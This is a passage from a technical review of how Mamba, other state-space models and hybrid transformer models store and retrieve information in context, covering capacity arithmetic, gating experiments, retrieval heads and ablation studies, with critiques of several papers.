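The bound can be turned into a number for Mamba-130M, whose state has 589,824 numbers. The figures that follow are plain arithmetic, not measurements from any of the papers. At 16 bits per number, the state has 9,437,184 bits. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random token carries log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. The state could therefore hold at most about

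9,437,184 / 15.6 ≈ 600,000 random tokens

This limit is nearly 300 times the length of the texts Mamba trained on. Ordinary text should take less space per token. Mamba-130M's perplexity of 10.56 on the Pile corresponds to 3.4 bits per token, so with ideal compression the limit would be closer to 2.8 million tokens.

The tasks that recurrent models fail need very little of this space:

| What the state must hold | Bits | 16-bit numbers |
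|---|---|---|
| 300 random letters | 1,410 | 89 |
| 70 phone numbers of ten random digits | 2,325 | 146 |
| 300 random tokens | 4,680 | 293 |
| 2,048 random tokens | 32,000 | 2,000 |

Counting the names in the phone book would increase the second row, but not enough to change the conclusion. The pretrained Mambas that Jelassi and colleagues tested are larger than Mamba-130M and have larger states, so the mismatch is greater for them. They acknowledge the mismatch, noting that a state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough bits to store at least 2,000 tokens.

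Mamba could never reach 600,000 tokens, because the bound allows any way of packing and unpacking the state. Mamba can only shrink the numbers in its state, add to them and take weighted sums, and a weighted sum cannot pick out the last few binary digits of a number. Several layers probably also store overlapping information. But even if each number reliably held only a tenth of a bit, the state would have room for about 3,800 random tokens. The bound therefore shows that Mamba must fail on a long enough text, but it doesn't explain why Mamba fails on a phone book of 70 entries.

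### A phone book with the question first

Yarden and colleagues removed the storage problem by naming the person to look up before giving the phone book, so the model only had to carry one ten-digit phone number, or 33 bits, to the end. Their main model, an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from Nvidia, has a state of 58.7 million numbers, but its accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book grew from 20 to 200 entries. The 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral-Mamba showed similar trends on phone books of up to 500 entries.

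Their proposed cause is that Mamba learns too late that an entry matters. In Mamba's simplified update, hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ, the gate gₜ depends only on the current token's vector at that layer. To keep the right phone number, the layer needs a large gate at its digits and small gates at everything after them. Suppose 2,000 more tokens follow the target (all the gates are invented):

| Gate at the target | Gate at later tokens | Target's weight at the end | Last token's weight |
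|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00014 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

In the top row, the layer processes the target like any other token, and the answer is almost lost among newer entries. A large gate only at the target is enough to make the answer stand out.

To test this idea, Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This flag added at most two tokens and more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books. In a version with professions instead of phone numbers, linear probes could read the target's profession from the state more accurately and at earlier layers when the flag was present. The gates also separated the target's digits from other digits earlier and more strongly.

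They then ran the prompt without the flag, but gave the target's ten digits the gate values from the run with the flag. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the original gates at the ten digits by a constant made the model's accuracy nearly perfect, while shrinking them made the model fail.

This is strong evidence that the state can hold the answer and that the model can read it out once it is there. It is weaker evidence about how easily Mamba could fix the problem, because the researchers chose the ten tokens knowing the answer and changed every layer at once, about 72,000 gate values in total.

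The remaining experiments concern timing. With the flag, a token's vector shows within one or two layers, rather than the usual nearly ten, whether the entry matters. The gates then take several more layers to respond. When Yarden and colleagues transferred the flagged gates to a growing number of layers, starting from the first, most of the improvement came from early and middle layers. In some of these, the token's vector already showed that the entry mattered, but the gates did not yet respond.

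A transformer can tolerate such a delay better because it can select an entry when the question is repeated at the end, whereas Mamba has to select what to store as each token passes. Still, many of the Nvidia model's 56 layers come after the gates have begun to respond, and it is unclear why these layers don't store the phone number instead. They may never have learned to, which would make training part of the cause. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the problem comes from standard training or from computing the gate from a single token's vector.

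The study did not test a transformer. The claim that transformers do better when the question comes first is from earlier work by Waleffe and colleagues. Measuring how many layers a transformer of the same size needs to mark the right entry would show whether the delay is specific to Mamba. The study also can't explain failures when the question comes last, because no entry is more relevant than another while the model reads the phone book. The gates then have to store every entry, and interference between entries is a more likely cause.

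### Retrieval in models trained under the same conditions

Jelassi and colleagues tested the original Mamba but no hybrids. Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (*Retrievit*, 2026) trained transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids with 150 to 160 million parameters on two retrieval tasks, using three random seeds and three learning rates.

In the lookup task, the model receives up to 100 tokens and then a pair of tokens from that text, and must output the three tokens that followed the pair in the text. In the position task, it receives 200 tokens in random order and then one of them again, and must output that token's position, using a separate set of 200 position tokens. The table compares transformers with and without rotary position embeddings, which build the distance between tokens into attention.

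| | Transformer with position embeddings | Transformer without them | Mamba-2 | Hybrid with alternating layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed for lookup | Less than Mamba-2 | About as much as Mamba-2 | About 10 times as much as the hybrid | Least |
| Lookup in texts of up to 1,000 tokens, after training on 100 | Poor | Similar to Mamba-2 | Better than the transformer with position embeddings | Near perfect except at the longest lengths |
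| Examples needed for the position task | About 7 million | About 12 million | Not learned in 20 million | About 12 million |

The transformer's advantage in lookup depends on its position embeddings, which speed up learning but hurt performance on longer texts, where Mamba-2 does better. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues reported that transformers clearly beat recurrent models at lookup in longer strings. Their study and the one that found Mamba-2 ahead used different training lengths and versions of Mamba, so position embeddings alone may not explain the reversal.

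Models also differ when the pair occurs several times with different continuations. If the pair comes before the text, Mamba-2 chooses the continuation from the last part of the text more than 80% of the time. Transformers and alternating hybrids choose about evenly among the occurrences. One would expect a model to prefer the latest match if it relies on a state whose older contents fade or are overwritten.

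The position task produced a difference in representations that could easily go undetected in similarity scores computed on ordinary text. Every model with Mamba layers learned similar vectors for the tokens of neighbouring positions. In pure Mamba-2, the vectors formed a smooth spiral from the first position to the last when projected onto two dimensions. Transformers developed no such order, with or without position embeddings. All the models were trained on the same data, with no credit for near misses, so the architecture is the likely cause. Mamba plausibly tracks position through gradual changes in its state, so that neighbouring positions have similar states. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect that this structure slows learning, but they did not test that directly.

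Mamba and the hybrids also learned positions near the beginning and end of the sequence before those in the middle. The transformer stayed at chance for about 7 million examples and then learned all positions at almost the same time.

### Room, use of the state and training

The most direct way to test whether Mamba's state is too small is to enlarge it. Jelassi and colleagues tried 16 to 256 numbers per channel in their copying models and found that 32 worked best. If storage had been the limit, 256 should have worked best. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that going from 16 to 64 improved lookup, but Mamba still did worse than a transformer with position embeddings, and no state size was enough for the position task.

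The improvement in lookup doesn't mean the smallest state was full. A 100-token text from their 30-token vocabulary carries only 491 bits. A larger state probably helps by letting the model keep entries further apart, so reading one picks up less of the others. State size can therefore matter in practice even when the state is far from the counting bound.

The case that the model uses its state poorly is strongest when the question comes first, because changing the gates in that setting restored accuracy without changing the state's size or the model's weights. Nobody has shown a similar result for questions that come last. Amplifying the gates for one entry would then help only with a question about that entry and might damage the others. A fairer test would train new gates for the whole phone book and freeze the rest of the model.

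The effect of too little practice at recall is harder to separate from the effect of the architecture. Pythia and Mamba trained on the same amount of the same text, but the amount that was enough for Pythia may not have been enough for Mamba. Mamba needed 10 times as many examples as transformers to learn to copy short strings and 100 times as many for long ones. The order of training examples also matters, since starting with short distances helped the small recurrent models in the previous section learn to recall.

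None of these four studies fine-tuned a large pretrained Mamba on recall. Fine-tuning one on phone books, then testing it on longer ones than it was trained on, would show how much training can improve its recall. If its accuracy rose to Pythia's level, the original gap came from the pretrained weights. If accuracy levelled off well below that, repeating the training with a larger state would test whether interference between entries sets the limit.

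## Retrieval heads in Llama, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) argue in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* that Mamba's weakness at copying and lookup explains much of its deficit on ordinary benchmarks, not only on tests built to expose that weakness. They also argue that the weakness comes from a few heads, not the whole network. They compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer; Llamba-8B, which has Mamba-2 layers in place of Llama's attention; and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which consists only of Mamba layers.

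### Mamba's implicit attention

Comparing heads across these models requires something in Mamba that corresponds to a head. An attention head computes a grid of weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Mamba computes no such grid, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* derives one by unrolling the state update. Within one channel, the weight of token j in the output at token i is

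α(i, j) = Σ rᵢ × aⱼ₊₁ × aⱼ₊₂ × … × aᵢ × bⱼ

where a and b are the factors in Mamba's state update, rᵢ is the read-out weight at token i, and the sum runs over the channel's 16 numbers of state. The b factors act somewhat like keys and the read-out weights like queries.

Every channel is then a small attention head. Falcon-Mamba-7B has 8,192 of these heads per layer, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Mamba-2 has fewer, larger heads, and Llamba-8B has 32 per layer, like Llama.

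The formula also shows a restriction that attention doesn't have. Suppose a channel had only one number of state, with b = 1, 2, 1 and 1 for four tokens, a₂ = 0.5, a₃ = 0.8, a₄ = 0.9, r₃ = 1 and r₄ = 3 (all invented). Its weights would be:

| Output at | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | none |
| Token 4 | 1.08 | 4.32 | 2.7 | 3 |

Token 4 draws on the first three tokens in the same proportions as token 3 did, because each of its weights on them is 2.7 times token 3's. The read-out and the gate cannot change these proportions, since each multiplies the whole row. A channel with 16 numbers of state has 16 such patterns, and the current token only determines how to mix them. An attention head, by contrast, computes new weights over all earlier tokens for every query.

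This version covers only the state update. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the gate and the short convolution, which gives more accurate maps.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the model has to answer with a letter. One question asks for the central node of 802.11 (Wi-Fi) operations and offers "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port", each on its own line. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the correct continuation is B. Bick and colleagues describe two kinds of head that connect the answer to its letter:

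1. A gather head condenses each option into its last token. At the line break after "B. Access Point", it attends to the tokens of that option and writes a summary of them into the line break's vector.
2. An aggregate head in a later layer works at the end of the prompt. It attends to the four line breaks, gives the most weight to the one for option B, and copies its summary into the final vector, from which the model predicts "B".

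A model could have learned that access points are the central nodes of Wi-Fi networks and still fail at either step. It would then have to guess the letter, which gives a score of 25%. Benchmarks such as ARC and HellaSwag avoid this problem because they usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. Bick and colleagues call six benchmarks of this kind "knowledge-focused".

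In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found both kinds of head in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters. They could only partly explain its "correct letter" heads, because their account did not fully hold when they randomised the answer labels. Bick and colleagues argue that these heads do more than pick letters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B an invented dictionary with lines such as "scallops:84" and asked for one of the values. With 20 entries, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time. Removing one gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing one aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

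The two steps resemble induction. In the dictionary, Llama stores the pair at the line break, one token after the value. Mamba-130M also stores its pairs one token late, so this delay may not be unique to models with a short convolution.

### Cutting the models down to a few heads

To find the heads that matter, Bick and colleagues removed layers one at a time from the end of each model. Scores on the knowledge-focused benchmarks fell steadily, but MMLU scores stayed stable until the researchers removed one particular layer, then collapsed. The researchers kept that layer and everything before it, and called the result the minimal model. In Llama it has 18 of the 32 layers.

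They then removed single layers from the minimal model and restored them afterwards. Only the last two were critical for MMLU without being critical for the other benchmarks. Finally, they removed all the heads in those two layers except the few that seemed to gather or aggregate. These are the MMLU scores in percent:

| Model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both kinds | Only aggregate | Only gather | Neither |
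|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Llama retains 98% of its MMLU score with only one aggregate head, Llamba retains 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba retains 86% with four. These percentages understate the losses because guessing already gives a score of 25%. Counting only the score above guessing, the three models keep about 97%, 92% and 76%.

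Bick and colleagues write that removing either kind of head brings accuracy close to guessing in all three models. This is true of Llama, but Llamba and Falcon-Mamba still score 36 to 42% with one kind removed. Earlier layers in the two state-space models may do some of the gathering and aggregating, or their heads may do some of both. The two-step mechanism is clearly present in both models, but less cleanly divided.

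The experiment also doesn't show that a handful of heads can perform retrieval alone. Every head in the earlier layers stayed in place, including 512 heads in Llama. Llama depends on a single aggregate head only after the pruning has removed the alternatives. In the full Llama-3.1-8B, disabling 10 retrieval heads lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 61.9%, and disabling 20 lowered it to 38.1%.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the remaining heads work as described. They masked the grids so that gather heads could attend only within an option and aggregate heads only to the last token of each option. All three models scored as well as before. This is good evidence for the mechanism in Mamba, because the heads evidently work without attending to any other positions.

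### What the pruned Llama still knows

The minimal Llama scores 66% on MMLU but only 39% on the knowledge-focused benchmarks, where the full model scores 68.5%. Bick and colleagues take this to mean that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge.

A score of 39% is poor, since guessing would give about 33% on these benchmarks. But the pruned model must have information about law, medicine and physics to choose the right letter on two thirds of questions about them. A more plausible reading is that Llama's activations already identify the right option by layer 17, and that the model needs the remaining layers to turn this information into probabilities for whole sentences. One could test this by training linear probes on layer 17 of the minimal and full models to pick the correct option on the knowledge-focused benchmarks.

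The finding that MMLU depends on retrieval heads still holds despite this objection, but it supports the narrower claim that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still score low because of poor retrieval. It doesn't support the claim that a high score requires little knowledge.

### Smoother patterns in the state-space models

Llama's gather and aggregate heads have sharp patterns, with large weights on a few tokens. The patterns in Llamba and Falcon-Mamba are smoother. Their gather heads also put weight on tokens outside the option, and their aggregate heads put weight on the right line breaks but spread some of it to neighbouring tokens. Bick and colleagues attribute this to these models' continuously updated state, which blurs the boundaries between segments.

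Mamba's lack of a softmax probably contributes. If a head gives the four options match scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, softmax gives the first option a weight of 71%, and doubling all the scores raises it to 95%. A linear read-out gives the first option 50% of the total in both cases. A transformer can therefore sharpen a head by making its queries larger, whereas Mamba would have to push the wrong options' scores towards zero.

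In the masking test, removing the stray weight on neighbouring tokens did not improve the state-space models, which suggests that this weight does little harm. If smoothness reduces their accuracy, the more likely cause is weight on the line breaks of the wrong options, which the mask did not remove.

Bick and colleagues also conclude that state-space models spread retrieval over many weak heads, because disabling 30 of Llamba-8B's retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. The evidence from other tasks is less clear. On SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, Llamba-8B scored 20.0% before they disabled any heads, compared with 90.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so its score could not fall much. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, where the model must predict a word from a long passage, rose by 82%. The smaller Llamba-3B did not decline gradually either. Disabling 10 heads reduced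 its MMLU score by 19%, compared with 12% for Llama-3B and 9% for Llama-8B.

One piece of the evidence on Llama looks faulty. Bick and colleagues cite a ranking of the 50 most important heads for dictionary lookup to show that Llama-3.1-8B has two strong aggregate heads, numbers 24 and 27 of layer 17, but neither is in the ranking. The ranking probably belongs to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 24 heads per layer. None of the 50 heads has a number above 23, although Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, and six of the top seven are also in the ranking for Llama-3.2-3B. If the researchers also used this list to decide which heads to disable in Llama-3.1-8B, they need to redo the measurements for that model.

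### Putting attention back

Bick and colleagues tested whether a Mamba layer can replace an aggregate head. They trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately, then stacked these layers without training them together. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge-focused benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Restoring most layers barely changed the score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer gave 44%, and restoring heads 24 and 27 gave the same 50% as the whole layer, closing half the gap.

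That is a large effect for so small a change, but it doesn't show that a state-space model cannot do what the heads do. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, reaches about 61% on MMLU without any attention, so joint training raised the score more than restoring the heads did. A head taken from Llama also has an advantage in this experiment, because all the layers around it imitate Llama's.

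In their follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurt performance on dictionary lookup. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with Mamba-2 heads and trained the whole model jointly to imitate the original.

| Benchmark | No attention heads | Ten attention heads | All 512, retrained | Original Llama |
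|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 13.2 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| SWDE | 27.7 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| MMLU | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Average of six knowledge benchmarks | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 56.0 |

Averaged over the retrieval-heavy tasks (these four and LAMBADA), the model with ten attention heads reaches 95% of Llama's score, and the one with none reaches 49%. Dictionary lookup inflates the improvement because the researchers used that task to choose the heads. Without it, the figures are 93% and 66%, still a large gain from 2% of the heads.

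The choice of heads matters more than their number. Keeping all 128 heads in four evenly spaced layers (1, 5, 9 and 13) gave only 89%. With 20 attention heads, the model still averaged 90% after its recurrent state was cut to an eighth of its size, down from 96%. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may need more than ten heads.

MMLU improved the least. Ten heads recovered 2.9 of the 6.8 points lost by the model without attention, and the earlier experiment on layer 17 closed only half the gap. Attention heads thus restore almost all the lost performance on dictionary lookup and web extraction, but something else contributes to the difference on MMLU, the benchmark on which the 2025 paper bases most of its case.

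Hybrids trained from scratch also rely on their attention heads. Disabling nine heads in Zamba2-7B lowered its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%. But Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, find that the recurrent layers of such models help determine what the attention heads look for.

### What Llamba inherited from Llama

The three models do not provide three independent observations of the same mechanism. Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025), in *Llamba*, built Llamba-8B by distillation from Llama-3.1-8B, using a method from Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*. Its three stages used 12 billion tokens in total:

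1. Each Mamba-2 layer learns to reproduce the attention weights of the corresponding Llama layer. The training loss is ‖M_Llama − M_Llamba‖, the distance between Llama's grid of weights and Llamba's implicit one.
2. Each layer learns to reproduce the output of Llama's attention layer for the same input.
3. Llamba receives copies of Llama's feed-forward networks, embeddings and output matrix, and the whole model learns to match Llama's predicted probabilities.

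The first stage directly trains Llamba to have Llama's attention patterns, so finding gather and aggregate heads in it is not evidence that state-space models develop them on their own. Llamba also inherits their location, since both models have them in layers 16 and 17, but the head numbers differ. Llama's gather head is 22 and Llamba's is 10, while Llama's aggregate head is 24 and Llamba's are 3 and 9. Later training may have redistributed these functions among the heads in each layer.

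Llamba shows that Mamba-2 can carry out the retrieval mechanism fairly well after training designed to teach it. It also allows a clean comparison with Llama, because the two models start with identical feed-forward networks and embeddings, so the remaining differences come mostly from replacing attention with Mamba-2.

Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024, *Falcon Mamba*) trained Falcon-Mamba-7B from scratch on 5.8 trillion tokens of web text, books, code and mathematics, with a different tokenizer from Llama's. No stage of its training imitated Llama's attention, yet its critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64, at almost the same relative depth as Llama's. This model is the only independent evidence for convergence. Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B share their training data, so they would make a better test if they can answer enough multiple-choice questions.

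The same independence weakens the comparison of head counts, because Falcon-Mamba differs from Llama in data and training as well as architecture, and any of these could explain why it retains less of its score. The counts also use different units, since a Llama head carries 128 numbers per token and a Mamba channel carries one. Falcon-Mamba's four aggregate channels are 0.05% of the channels in their layer, while Llama's one head is 3% of the heads in its layer. Measured as a share of the layer, Falcon-Mamba's retrieval is more concentrated than Llama's.

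### Benchmark gaps between the architectures

The comparison of Llama and Llamba gives the strongest reason to think that retrieval causes part of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B and Llamba-8B average 69.0% and 68.7% on the six knowledge-focused benchmarks, but score 68.0% and 61.0% on MMLU. Llamba also took much longer in training to improve on MMLU than on the other benchmarks. If Llamba only had less knowledge, it should have scored lower on the other benchmarks too.

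The format of a question can make the same difference within one model. Bick and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge in the usual format and as a chat, in which the model has to write out its answer. Disabling 20 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% in the usual format and from 84.3% to 49.3% in the chat. They ran this comparison only on Llama models, so it doesn't show how the format affects state-space models.

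Training also affects these scores. Falcon-Mamba's MMLU score rose from 57.3% to 62.1% during the last stage of training, when Zuo and colleagues lowered the learning rate and added educational text and a small amount of instruction data. This 4.8-point gain is slightly larger than the 4.3 points by which the model still trails Llama-3.1-8B. Zuo and colleagues conclude that data and training matter more than architecture. Llamba also scored much higher on MMLU after distillation on educational rather than general web text, while its other scores hardly changed. These gains could reflect more knowledge, more practice with questions and lists, or both.

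Scoring the MMLU questions by the full text of each answer as well as by letter would separate the two explanations. If Falcon-Mamba matched Llama on the full text and trailed only on the letters, the gap would come from retrieval. For now, the size of the effect seems to depend on the benchmark. A few heads account for most of the difference on web extraction and about half of it on MMLU, and there is hardly any difference on the knowledge-focused benchmarks.

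## Where hybrid models do their recall

The attention and recurrent layers of a hybrid model are trained together, so researchers can switch off or replace one kind and compare the result with the intact model. An early study concluded that attention does all the recall. Later studies found that the recurrent layers determine what the attention layers search for, an effect researchers can easily miss when they switch layers off.

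### How much attention hybrids have

In *Nemotron-H*, Nvidia (2025) put attention in 4 of the 52 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 of the 118 layers of a 56-billion-parameter one, about 8% in both. Those totals include feed-forward layers. Attention makes up 14% of the smaller model's 28 layers that move information between tokens, and the table counts only layers that do this.

| Model | Attention layers | Recurrent layers | Share of attention |
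|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H (IBM) | 4 | 36 Mamba-2 | 10% |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 | 28 Mamba | 13% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 4 | 24 Mamba-2 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 8 | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12, limited to the last 2,048 tokens | 26 | 32% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 | 36 Mamba-2, side by side with attention | 50% |

Falcon-H1 is a parallel hybrid, in which each block runs attention and Mamba-2 on the same input and adds the results. The others are sequential.

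Developers of hybrid models use few attention layers mainly to save memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that with a 32,000-token context, one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model stores 128 MiB of keys and values, even when groups of heads share them. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1.05 MiB at any context length.

### Switching attention off

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 on finding a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. Michalak and Abreu kept the attention heads with the most concentrated weights and set the output of the rest to zero. With every head zeroed, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which helps some recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

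A few heads were enough to keep retrieval working, but the headline figure of 15% applies only to Jamba, where it means 5 of the 32 heads in each layer. The paper is also inconsistent about Jamba's threshold. Accuracy falls to zero at six heads in the results section and at four in the discussion, while the benchmark tests use five as the smallest number with near-perfect retrieval. Retrieval in RecurrentGemma-9B declined gradually from 16 heads and failed at two. RecurrentGemma-2B did well with two of its ten heads when the others were removed only while it wrote its answer. When heads were also removed while it read the prompt, its accuracy immediately fell to 20%.

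With five heads per layer, Jamba lost about 6 points on MMLU. With none it lost about 42, which fits the earlier evidence that MMLU depends on heads that gather and aggregate the answer options. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, Jamba lost 6.6 points with no heads and 9.1 with five, so the remaining heads lowered the score. Michalak and Abreu also write that the five-head model preserves 84% of MMLU performance. If that were the share of the original score, a 6-point loss would put the original at about 38, which could not fall by 42.

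They conclude that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. The experiment does not support this, because removing either the recurrent step or the attention step would bring accuracy to zero if retrieval needed both. One of their own results also counts against it. When they blocked all attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt and allowed it only during the answer, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the unmodified model. The keys and values that attention searched must then have come from vectors that only the recurrent and feed-forward layers had processed.

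Removing layers also does general damage to a model, whatever those layers do. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, measured this by removing random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.210 without the 6 attention layers and 0.206 without 6 random layers. Both figures are close to chance, so the benchmarks can't distinguish the effect of removing attention layers from that of removing random ones.

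Perplexity on Wikipedia text better distinguishes the effects of removing attention and removing the recurrent layers. It was 7.6 for the intact model, 625 without attention and 268,337 without the 18 recurrent layers. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154, so Borobia and colleagues conclude that removing attention is about 66 times less harmful. But that average comes almost entirely from one of the five trials, which removed the model's first layer. The other four averaged 350, so removing attention was somewhat worse than removing six typical layers.

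### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

A less destructive test leaves every layer in place and erases only what one kind of layer has stored. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. After each model read a context, they kept only its keys and values or only its recurrent state, then let it process a question normally.

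With only the keys and values, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up dictionary entries and list items. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero. For an instruction such as "answer only in French", the recurrent state preserved 70 to 80% of the models' success at following it, while the keys and values preserved about 1%. A model with only the keys and values could still name the requested language when asked, but it answered ordinary questions in English.

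The researchers then combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first context in the language requested in the second. This is the study's strongest result because both memories came from normal reading and neither was empty.

The recurrent state does hold some information about the content. After reading a list of words like "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only this state tended to wrongly identify "sleep" as a word on the list. It also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state seems to preserve the general subject and parts of words, but not which words occurred.

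The models probably scored zero on lookups because the recurrent layers of a hybrid get little training in recall when attention already does it. Lack of space cannot explain the score, because the models failed even on short dictionaries that use a tiny fraction of what the counting bound allows. Mamba models without attention manage at least some recall of this kind.

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that hybrid models rely more on attention than on the recurrent state for recall. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the test questions correctly when both could reach the context, 20.2% when only attention could and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 34.6% with both and 25.0% with attention alone, but left recurrent-only accuracy at 5.0%. The paper then added a second training pass in which attention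 couldn't see the context, so the recurrent state had to carry the information. Recurrent-only accuracy improved, and overall accuracy rose by 3.9 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning for the same amount of computation. This advantage was 8.0 points on longer texts and 0.2 on shorter ones.

The recurrent memory also mattered more when the answer didn't appear word for word in the text. With attention alone, the model kept 46% of its accuracy on those questions and 63% on the others.

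### How recurrent layers aim the search

In all these experiments the recurrent layers could still read the question. Zeng and colleagues studied what they do with it. Their prompts contain eight dictionary entries such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by "What is the value of mango?" In Qwen3.5-9B, where every three Gated DeltaNet layers precede one attention layer, the model finds the answer as follows:

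1. The recurrent layers 0 to 2 pass on the identity of each token in a form that later layers can use.
2. As the model reads the question, the recurrent state in layers 16 to 18 takes in the key, "mango".
3. At the last token of the prompt, these layers use their state to write a vector that specifies which entry to look for.
4. Attention layer 19 turns this vector into its query, finds the matching entry and copies "wood" towards the output.
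5. Attention layers 23 and 27 can carry out the same search again.

Zeng and colleagues call layers 0 to 2 the Encode block, layers 16 to 18 the Address block and layer 19 the reader. The Encode block needs no memory for this task, since replacing it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately left accuracy at 100%. The replacement did raise perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

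A test of the Address block used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Copying the block's output at the last token from the first run into the second made the model answer the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying only the block's recurrent state, taken one token earlier, worked equally well. Copying the block's input had no effect, so the information about which key to find was in the state.

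The Address block affects the attention query much more than the keys. The reader favoured the right entry on only about half the prompts when the researchers computed its query without the block, but on every prompt when they computed the keys without it.

Simply removing the block would have hidden its role. In the same prompts, accuracy stayed at 100%, even though the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later recurrent layers carry a weaker version of the key, and the later attention layers can use that when the stronger version is missing. The difference between removing and transplanting depends on the size of the model:

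| Model | Accuracy after removing the Address blocks | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the two largest models, several blocks do this job for different attention layers, and the researchers had to transplant them together. The 35B model uses only 3 billion of its parameters per token, which may explain why it has less redundancy than its total size suggests.

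The same step also transfers between recurrent designs. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address blocks of a 7-billion-parameter Granite, which uses Mamba-2, with the Gated DeltaNet block from Qwen3.5-9B, connected by fitted linear maps. Retrieval accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when the blocks were removed and 18% when the inserted block's recurrent part was switched off. The reverse swap reached only 46%, compared with 75% for Qwen cut off after layer 19 but otherwise intact, and 35% when its block was removed. These results come from one artificial task, but the transfer, like a successful stitch, is stronger evidence than a similarity score.

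### When the question does not name the key

Some questions require two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked "Where is the ball?" has to find Alice before it can look up her location. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested where this intermediate key appears in twelve models, including some ordinary transformers.

They took the residual vector at the last token of one story, in which Alice owns the ball and is in the office, and inserted it into another story at the same layer. The second story asks about a different object and has its own facts. The answer that becomes more likely indicates what the vector contained:

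| Answer | What the inserted vector contained |
|---|---|
| Office | The finished answer from the first story |
| Garden | The key "Alice", which the model then looked up in the second story |
| Kitchen | The position of the relevant fact in the list |
| Hall | None of these; a baseline for comparison |

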